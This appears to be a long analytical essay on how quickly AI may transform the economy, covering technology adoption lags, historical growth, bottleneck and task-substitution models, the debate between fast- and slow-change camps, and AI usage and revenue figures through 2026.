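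Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one item a day. It moves ten of them to redesigning production, and output drops to 90 items. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten designers are also producing something valuable. When the redesign is finished, they return to their old work and the firm makes 120 items a day. Measured productivity is now a third higher than during the redesign, but only 20 percent higher than before it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

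Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated this effect for computer hardware and software in the United States. After allowing for the hidden investment, they found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. An earlier version of their paper put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Together these figures imply that official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. That is a considerable error when measured growth is below 1 percent a year, but it is far too small to mean that another Industrial Revolution went unmeasured.

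The J-curve means that disappointing statistics in a technology's early years are weak evidence that it is useless. They aren't evidence that it is useful either, because a firm that wastes workers' time on a failed redesign produces the same dip in measured productivity. The theory also doesn't specify how long the dip lasts, since a firm might take three months or thirty years to finish its redesign.

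### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely, with a mean of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39 in the paper's 2008 version.

Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these dates from the way use of each technology grew, since few countries recorded when it began. Use tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so if a country's merchant fleet is still expanding steeply when America's has levelled off, that country probably started later. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. But nearly a third of their estimates implied that a country had adopted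 a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it, and they discarded these.

Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the lags had been shrinking long before computers. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

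| Technology | Year the clock starts | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Their fitted trend for the typical lag is

lag ≈ e^(4.35 − 0.0111 × (*year of invention* − 1820)),

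which gives about 56 years for a technology invented in 1850, 32 for 1900 and 11 for 2000. The lag halves for every 62 years by which an invention is more recent. But the trend accounts for less than half of the variation, and solar power and electric cars are far above it.

Adoption lags have probably shortened, but the most recent figures overstate how much. The data end in 2023, so for a technology launched in 2009, the average leaves out any country that takes more than 14 years to adopt it. For mobile networks, Fink and colleagues also counted people who lived within range of a signal, whether or not they used it.

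An adoption lag measures only when a country starts using a technology. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries typically used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as rich countries did. American factories adopted electric motors decades before they benefited much from them.

### When to start the clock

How long electricity took to transform manufacturing depends on the starting date. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that a moving magnet can generate a current. According to the University of Houston's *Early Dynamos*, engineers in Paris built the first practical generator in 1870.

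| Starting point | Year | Years until the productivity surge that began in 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 1831 | 88 |
| First practical generator | 1870 | 49 |
| First sale of power | 1882 | 37 |
| Cheap power from utilities | 1914–17 | 2 to 5 |

Fink and colleagues measured the lag for 4G from its commercial launch, but the lag for electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. The 1973 starting point is debatable, because New Yorkers could hire an electric taxi in 1897. Counting from 1897 would make the average lag 113 years instead of 37. But a 37-year lag from 1973 ends in 2010, about when large carmakers began to sell modern electric cars in quantity, so counting from those sales would reduce the lag to almost nothing.

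For estimating how soon a product already on sale will change the economy, an earlier technology's first sale is a better starting date than its invention, because nobody could have bought it in the years between. The date it became good enough to be useful would be better still in principle, since few people want a product that barely works, but that date is easiest to recognise afterwards. A factory owner in 1905, for example, might reasonably have thought that electricity was already good enough.

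### Steady growth in the United States

The strongest evidence for slow change is that income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since about 1870. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none moved the growth rate far from 2 percent for long. A forecaster in 1900 who ignored every invention and extended the trend would have predicted average income a century later fairly well.

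While income grew at this steady average rate, the share of American workers who farmed fell from about half in 1870 to less than 2 percent now. At 2 percent a year, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly fivefold over an 80-year life.

Fast change in one part of the economy can also have a small effect on the total. David and Wright report that in the 1920s, output per unit of labour and capital grew by 76 percent in manufacturing. It grew by 22 percent in the whole private economy, because farming and other sectors improved much more slowly.

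Some economists reply that growth would have fallen without these inventions. By 1900, engineers had been improving steam engines for over a century and were running out of large improvements to make. On this view, electricity and cars replaced fading sources of growth. Suppose growth would otherwise have declined evenly from 2 percent a year to zero over fifty years. Inventions that kept it at 2 percent would have left people about 65 percent richer after fifty years than they would have been without them, even though the growth rate never changed.

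This reply is plausible, but nobody can observe how the American economy would have grown without electricity. It also requires a reason why new inventions offset the decline almost exactly, decade after decade. Perhaps the country employed more and more researchers as discoveries became harder. If so, even a very important technology raises the growth rate only if it adds more to growth than is lost as the effects of older technologies fade.

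### Times when growth sped up

The 2 percent trend is recent. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long the world economy took to double in size:

| Doubling ended in | Approximate years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

These figures describe total output, so they include population growth, but they show that an economy can speed up greatly.

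In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of history into three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew about a hundred times faster in each new period than in the one before. He wrote that this "weakly suggests" another period might begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days.

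Other writers think growth accelerates smoothly, because a larger economy has more people to think of new ideas. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling took 100 years, the next would take 50, then 25, and so on. All the doublings together would take only 200 years, after which the economy would be infinitely large. Growth therefore can't follow this pattern forever, and in DeLong's figures it stopped doing so after 1975.

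AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* links the recent slowdown in economic growth to falling population growth. It adds that slower population growth might not limit the economy if machines could replace human labour, but says it is unclear whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown.

The early figures are also mostly educated guesses, because nobody measured world output in the year 1000. In an online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had modelled such data doubted that "fancy math" gave more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate". We can be much more confident that growth rose greatly with industrialization than that it followed any particular curve.

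Even these transitions looked slow to people who lived through them. Farming spread over thousands of years. British income per person probably grew by less than 1 percent a year until about 1830, decades after James Watt improved the steam engine. A transition can therefore greatly raise long-run growth while changing little in a typical decade.

### Countries and industries that changed quickly

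War has produced some of the fastest changes. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and converted their factories to make weapons. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941. The factory completed few aircraft at first, but by 1944 it was producing about one every hour.

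The government made this possible by paying for factories, guaranteeing sales and restricting other uses of steel and rubber. Factory owners no longer had to wait for old machines to wear out or worry about finding customers. But engineers already knew how to build aircraft and run assembly lines, so the war is better evidence of how fast people can spread a known technology when money hardly matters than of how fast they can work out what to do with a new one.

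German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later. Within another decade, nuclear weapons had changed how the great powers planned for war. Only a few governments had to adopt them, and a single use was enough to convince the others. Nuclear power came from the same discovery but needed the support of investors, regulators and local residents. It has never supplied even a fifth of the world's electricity.

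Whole economies have also changed quickly. Comin and Hobijn report that income per person in Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew by about 6 percent a year from 1960 to 1995. At that rate, income rises almost eightfold in 35 years, compared with a doubling at the American rate. These economies had adopted technologies invented before 1950 very late, in many cases later than sub-Saharan Africa, but they adopted newer ones quickly. Their record is strong evidence that people can adapt to growth of more than 2 percent a year.

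East Asian countries could copy machines, factory layouts and business methods that richer countries had spent decades developing. The first country to use a technology has to develop these for itself. East Asia's growth therefore shows that societies can absorb change quickly once they know what to build, and that some of the delay in electrification came from not knowing this.

### Sudden jumps in technology

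In *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology itself improved suddenly. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention raised it by 150, the jump was worth 150 years. Of 38 trends, 20 contained a jump worth at least 10 years and 15 contained one worth at least 100.

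Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted ten events that clearly and abruptly added more than a century of progress on some measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than ordinary explosives, and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which cut the time to send a message from more than a week to hours. Some of the ten might look abrupt only because records are patchy.

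These counts would overstate how common jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts chose trends it thought might contain them. AI Impacts suggests treating its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, but that figure depended on one writer's judgement of what was big. Jumps seem uncommon, but not rare enough for forecasters to ignore.

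A technology can improve suddenly without causing a jump in the economy. The first Atlantic cable, laid in 1858, failed within weeks. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched that year, is also on Grace's list because it was so much larger than earlier ships, but it lost money carrying passengers. It was more useful in 1866, when it laid a cable that lasted.

### What a few cases can tell us about the next one

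The world economy has moved to a much faster rate of growth only twice, with farming and with industry. Economists have called many other technologies broadly transformative, including lasers and the internet, but David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. A cautious count gives perhaps five good cases. If each technology of this kind had a 20 percent chance of transforming an economy within ten years, there would still be about a 33 percent chance that all five were slow, so five slow cases would not show that the next one must be slow too.

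Adoption lags vary widely in larger collections of ordinary technologies. In Fink and colleagues' data, the middle 80 percent run from 7 to 81 years. Differences between technologies account for 58 percent of the variation, compared with 28 percent for differences between countries alone. A forecaster therefore learns more from the details of a new technology than from the average lag of past ones.

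These cases suggest that technologies spread slowly when users had to replace expensive equipment or work out new ways to organise production, as American factory owners did. They spread faster when users could copy someone else's methods, when a government paid for the changes, or when only a few organisations had to adopt them. Electric motors took almost forty years to transform factories partly because they needed new buildings. A technology that works in existing buildings could avoid that delay, but its users might still need years to learn how to reorganise their work.

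## Do bottlenecks slow AI's effects however capable it becomes?

The best-developed case for slow change is that AI speeds up only some of the steps between a discovery and its effects, and the other steps limit the overall pace. A drug company with brilliant software still has to test its drugs on patients. This argument doesn't depend on the future being unpredictable or on societies damping shocks. It is also compatible with AI becoming very capable, so better models alone can't refute it. AI does avoid one possible bottleneck, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection and don't need new buildings to use it.

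### From a new model to a changed workplace

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four successive stages, from the invention of an AI method to its spread through society, and argue that each has its own speed limit.

Progress in AI methods depends on computer hardware and on researchers' willingness to try unfashionable ideas. For decades, most researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on these limits on progress.

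Turning a method into a reliable product can take far longer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect more data, but this took over two decades. Car companies can't safely let their software learn from a million crashes the way a chess program can learn from a million lost games. Developers also need knowledge that firms have never written down, so they may have to learn each industry's work separately. Anyone using AI to find better drugs or economic policies also eventually has to test them on people.

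Users then have to find out what a product does well and change their routines. Organisations often have good reason to adopt it even more slowly. Epic, which makes software for medical records, produced a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

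Other institutions are slow for worse reasons. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. People can already see this problem without the help of a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often speeds up work that wasn't holding anyone back. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times faster, each may file ten times as many, and the case may take as long as before.

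Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI won't escape such limits by improving itself, as many people expect it to, because the limits are outside the AI. Rewriting its own code doesn't give a system access to a hospital's records or change the law on medical devices. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project dispute the limit on products. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. They argue that self-driving cars took decades because present AI needs far more experience than a person does, and that later systems may need less.

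That is a good reply about learning, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent sure that its cars did no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take three years to cover that distance. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but it would expose more people to cars that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

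### Cowen's reasons

Cowen reached a similar conclusion in his February 2025 essay. He expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, and his doubts are about the economy rather than the technology.

One reason is the "cost disease" that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages and still sell cheaper goods. Schools and orchestras have to raise wages too, or their staff will leave, but a string quartet still needs four players, so their prices rise. People therefore spend a growing share of their money on the services that improve least. Cowen thinks slow, inefficient and often government-funded sectors already make up a large part of the economy, and that AI will increase their share by making everything else cheaper.

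He also expects human bottlenecks to matter more as AI improves. If AI finds good ideas for drugs ten times faster, the pace of new medicines will depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Suppose finding a drug takes three years, and testing and approving it takes seven. Finding it ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 7.3, and even finding it instantly would leave 7. But AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. If it raised the share that pass from one in ten to one in five, regulators would approve twice as many drugs without working any faster.

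His third reason comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In some kinds of work, the worst part sets the quality of the whole. Cowen compares this to a basketball team with one weak defender, since opponents can keep passing to the player he guards. He thinks that when people work with AI, the people will soon be the weakest part, and much of the AI's extra intelligence will go to waste.

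In support, he notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that adding intelligence doesn't raise productivity dramatically. This is weak evidence about AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of a clever program, while a clever employee does only one person's work.

Cowen added that market prices showed no sign that investors, who knew about AI, expected a rapid transformation. Prices are useful evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong, but these prices reflect only what investors expected in early 2025.

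### How much can one slow task hold back?

Whether a bottleneck matters depends on how easily people can do without the thing in short supply. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. The elasticity is near zero for left and right shoes, because a second left shoe can't replace a missing right one, and very high for two brands of petrol.

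Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, and *A* and *B* are the amounts of each that get done. With an elasticity of σ, output is

[½*A*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*B*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

or simply √(*A* × *B*) when σ is 1. Both amounts start at 1, so output does too. AI then makes workers on task *A* far more productive, while the number of workers on each task stays the same. The table gives the resulting output.

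| Elasticity | *A* is 10 times as productive | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, however good AI becomes at task *A*. A tenfold improvement provides most of that gain, and later improvements add little. With an elasticity of 2, each tenfold improvement adds more output than the last, because people can increasingly substitute *A* for *B*.

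The same example produces Baumol and Bowen's cost disease. When *A* becomes 100 times as productive and the elasticity is 0.5, *A*'s share of income falls from a half to about 1 percent, and the rest goes to the task that AI didn't improve. With an elasticity of 2, *A*'s share rises to 91 percent.

Assuming that workers stay in their current jobs overstates the bottleneck. If most of the workers who did *A* could move to *B*, output would rise 3.3-fold instead of doubling, even with an elasticity of 0.5. But a translator needs time to retrain as a nurse, so this extra gain may take years to arrive.

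### Weak links in the American economy

In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to work out how much such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, limit growth in the United States. In their model, a machine that can do a task replaces the worker who did it, but one task can't easily replace another. For example, a restaurant with perfect booking software still needs a cook. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, lower than any in the table.

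They first imagine that machines can do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Work that someone could do remotely on a computer is, by one estimate, a third of the economy, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by a little under a fifth. If the elasticity of substitution between this work and the rest of the economy were 0.5 instead, the gain would be 50 percent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that economists can't measure well for machines that don't exist yet.

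*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarises a later article by Jones, gives a gain of 19 percent even if cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula produces that figure when the elasticity is 0.2.

Much could change even with these small gains. If machines did all the office work, output would rise by less than a fifth, but millions of people would have to find something else to do. The calculation doesn't count whatever they did next, or any discoveries that made the remaining tasks easier.

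Jones and Tonetti's full model does include discoveries. Machines help people find new ideas, and the ideas improve the machines, which can then take over more tasks. They based the model's numbers on American growth since 1950. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also estimate that 87 percent of the growth in productivity since 1950 would have been lost if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines that year.

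This history rests on a rather shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, an exercise they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then project growth under two assumptions. If machines keep improving at the average pace of American business, economic growth creeps up from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income is impossible, so by then the model no longer describes a real economy.)

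In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a newer version in which growth on the fast path reaches 13 percent a year, enough to double an economy in less than six years. Weak links therefore produce slow change only when machines also improve fairly slowly. Weak links delay the explosion even on the fast path, but growth of 10 percent a year would still be well above the 6 percent that transformed South Korea and Taiwan.

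Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, unlimited automation of the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. On Jones and Tonetti's slower path, growth figures in the two cases would be too similar to tell apart for about 75 years.

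Bottlenecks may slow AI's benefits without slowing its harms. Jones points out that when every link in a chain matters, someone who breaks one link can do great damage. A hacker who uses AI to shut down a payment system doesn't have to wait for banks to reorganise. AI could therefore cause disasters before it adds much to economic growth.

### If machines can do the remaining tasks

A bottleneck holds back growth only while it stays hard to improve. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and doubts that the model will persuade people who expect AI to be unlike earlier machines. Past automation took over tasks one at a time. If a single system could learn nearly any task, it might automate the difficult ones soon after the easy ones.

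Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering once the scarce tasks no longer need human workers. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class and calming a confused dementia patient at night. The blogger expects robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks economic growth requires, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

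The logic is sound, but the date is a guess because it depends on robots improving at physical work as fast as software has improved at mental work. The blogger gives little evidence that they will. Some robots have become much more dexterous, but performing well in a laboratory demonstration is much easier than doing an electrician's work in unfamiliar old houses.

Economists have studied what would follow if machines could do everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), for example, explores how growth could become explosive if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas. The main reason is that firms can build machines much faster than societies can raise and train workers.

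In today's economy, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 26 percent, because the same people have to run them (this uses the standard model from the earlier comparison of bombs and inventions, with an α of one third). If machines did all the work, including building more machines, doubling them would double output. Suppose such an economy invests a fifth of its output, loses 5 percent of its machines to wear each year, and needs $2.50 worth of machines for each dollar of yearly output. Investment alone makes it grow by

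0.20/2.50 − 0.05 = 0.03,

or 3 percent a year. That is hardly an explosion. But if better designs halve the machinery needed to $1.25, growth rises to 11 percent, and if they halve it again, to 27 percent. Machines that also do research could keep finding better designs, so the growth rate itself would keep rising.

Growth would still run into physical limits. Conversable Economist notes that AI can't create land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to become a bottleneck. Unlike delays from slow committees, these limits may take hold only after the economy has become many times larger, so a shortage of land would do little to slow the first doubling.

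Explosive growth may not require full automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in a review of this literature, describes a recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

### Can the slowest organisations set the pace?

Every step in a chain has to wait for the slowest one, but a slow firm doesn't always hold up its industry, because customers can leave it for a faster one. This supports the claim by Alexander and his colleagues that the boldest users set the pace. Alexander describes fellow doctors who didn't wait for a hospital to spend months choosing a system. They type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of doctors' use of AI is mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes, and that the risk of a malpractice suit discourages doctors from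 handing over their decisions.

New firms can also avoid the reorganisation that old ones need. An accounting firm that starts with AI has no existing departments to merge and no partners to persuade. But new firms take time to displace old ones. If they begin with 1 percent of the market and their share grows by 30 percent a year, they need about 15 years to reach half. If their share doubles every year, they need less than six. They would grow more slowly in fields such as medicine and education, where newcomers need licences and customers care about reputation. In air traffic control, they could not compete by setting up a second system in the same airspace.

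Competition may force cautious organisations to move faster than they would like, but companies that rush can also lose to more careful competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where Uber, which they describe as notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, while the more careful Waymo moved ahead. Regulators made this outcome possible by threatening to revoke licences.

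No regulator has that power over rival armies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures, so their case for slow change doesn't cover the area where rivalry may be strongest. The AI Futures Project counts armed forces among the most important early users, and cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts show that the department wanted AI, but not that officers had learned to use it well. Still, a general who believes an enemy is about to gain a decisive advantage has less reason than a hospital to wait for more testing.

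### Faster research inside a few laboratories

Alexander and his colleagues' main argument is about the AI companies themselves. These companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can adopt a new model as soon as they have trained it. If AI speeds up their research, they could develop far more capable systems while hospitals and schools are still learning to use the old ones.

AI research also has bottlenecks. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing programs and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming 100 times faster, her work goes only about twice as fast, as in the two-task example with an elasticity of 0.5. But AI might also choose better experiments. If she needs only a fifth as many, her work goes more than nine times as fast as it did without AI. How much AI can speed up research therefore depends partly on how far better judgement can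 reduce the number of experiments needed, and the two camps have no agreed measure of that.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even very fast research matters little until people deploy the results. Their argument is more convincing for economic growth than for power or danger. A laboratory that uses an AI system for its own research has already deployed it, and a few users may be enough to design a weapon or break into computer networks. Alexander and his colleagues also think a superintelligence could help its owners influence officials and get through bureaucratic procedures faster. That might work on a regulator who lacks staff or information, but less well on one who understands the proposal and opposes it.

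### Where the two camps agree

In a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), members of both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, workers whose tasks AI takes over can probably move to other tasks, and the tasks that AI can't do will limit the gains from AI.

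Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results won't be normal at all. This is a large concession about bottlenecks, because a system that learns new tasks better than people do would also be better at whatever work remained. They can accept this because they think strong AGI depends on the system's environment as well as its design. In their view, a laboratory can't build such a system by improving its methods alone, so developers would need a long period of trial and error in the real world.

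The two camps still disagree widely about dates. According to the statement, which Asterisk published in November 2025, the three AI 2027 authors who signed it had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. High test scores wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both camps thought AI might match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

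### Human by necessity or by habit?

Much of this dispute depends on why the slow steps are slow. Some need people or time for reasons no machine can change. Others involve people only because machines can't yet do the work, or because laws and customs require a person.

| Slow step | Why it is slow now | What could speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring an old building | Robots aren't dexterous enough | Better robots |
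| Testing a drug | Laws require trials, and some side effects take years to appear | New laws and better predictions, but only partly |
| Modernising air traffic control | Institutions struggle to carry out reforms | Political pressure |
| Teaching a kindergarten class | Robots couldn't cope, and many parents want a person | Better robots, if parents change their minds |
| Expanding the power supply | Builders need equipment, permits and land | Robots and new laws, until land runs short |

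AI could speed up most of these steps, but only partly. If a drug causes heart disease after five years, researchers who only watch patients need five years to find out. They might learn sooner if an AI model could predict the effect from early blood tests, but they would first need evidence that its predictions were reliable, and some of that evidence would take years to collect.

People can keep preferring humans even when machines perform better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still prefer to watch humans play. If parents feel the same about kindergarten teachers, humans may keep doing that job for generations. But nearly everything else could change in that time, so a lasting bottleneck of this kind would limit economic growth more than it would protect the old way of life.

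Habits and laws are harder to forecast, because people can defend them or give them up. The United States converted its car industry to making weapons in only a few years once its leaders thought the war required it. People can also create bottlenecks on purpose to slow a technology down. The AI Futures Project is best known for expecting very fast change, but in July 2026 it proposed that governments and companies delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

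## Is AI spreading and changing work faster than earlier technologies did?

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in less than four years, but in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity. Both can be true, because people can use a technology without getting much more done, and a worker can get more done without her firm selling more. To judge how fast AI is changing work, we need to look separately at how many people use it, what they pay for it, what they produce with it, and whether profits, jobs and economic growth have changed.

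### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The number more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and rose by half in the following year. In December 2026, OpenAI announced that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and the weekly figures count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

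The best record of business use of AI in the United States comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, so a bakery that used AI only to write advertisements would now count. The share jumped to 17.3 percent, almost certainly because the question changed.

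Under the new wording, the share rose to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Census figures. If that rise of about 8 percentage points a year continued, half of American businesses would use AI by around the end of 2029. In October, an executive order led the Bureau to change the question again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The share hardly changed, at 24.2 and then 25.0 percent.

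Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that about 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used it by October, up from around 30 percent in February. Among health care businesses, 27.6 percent used it, slightly above the national average, although people who expect slow change often cite hospitals as an example of caution. That figure doesn't distinguish using AI to choose treatments from using it to write letters.

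Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), Goldman Sachs found that 86 percent of American small businesses that had taken part in its training programme used AI. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most owners to try new tools.

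Much of this use is shallow. Only 15 percent of the Goldman Sachs group had fully integrated AI into their main operations, and the executives in Yotzov's survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Computers and the internet at the same age

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared how quickly Americans took up generative AI, the personal computer and the internet. They counted from the year each technology reached a mass market: 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM launched its PC; 1995 for the internet, when it opened fully to commercial traffic; and 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly 40 percent of adults used generative AI after two years, compared with about 20 percent for the internet after two years and about 20 percent for computers after three.

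The comparison makes AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is, because anyone who tried a free chatbot on a phone they already owned counts as a user, while a family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to spend thousands of dollars in today's money. Bick and his colleagues found that at work, where employers bought the computers, AI had spread about as fast as the PC.

Comparisons with social media have a similar problem. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. But when Facebook reached that number in 2012, only about 2.4 billion people were online, compared with roughly 6 billion now. Facebook's first billion was about 40 percent of all internet users, while ChatGPT's was about 17 percent.

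The time countries take to adopt new technologies had been shrinking for well over a century before ChatGPT, so AI's faster start than the PC's is roughly what observers should have expected.

### What customers pay

Revenue is better evidence that people find AI useful than the number who try it for free. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, including about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). OpenAI's revenue in that quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue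 soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

The quarterly figures are unaudited, and the two companies count revenue differently. Reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September range from $50 billion to $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 140 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47 percent in the third. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still multiply by nearly five in a year.

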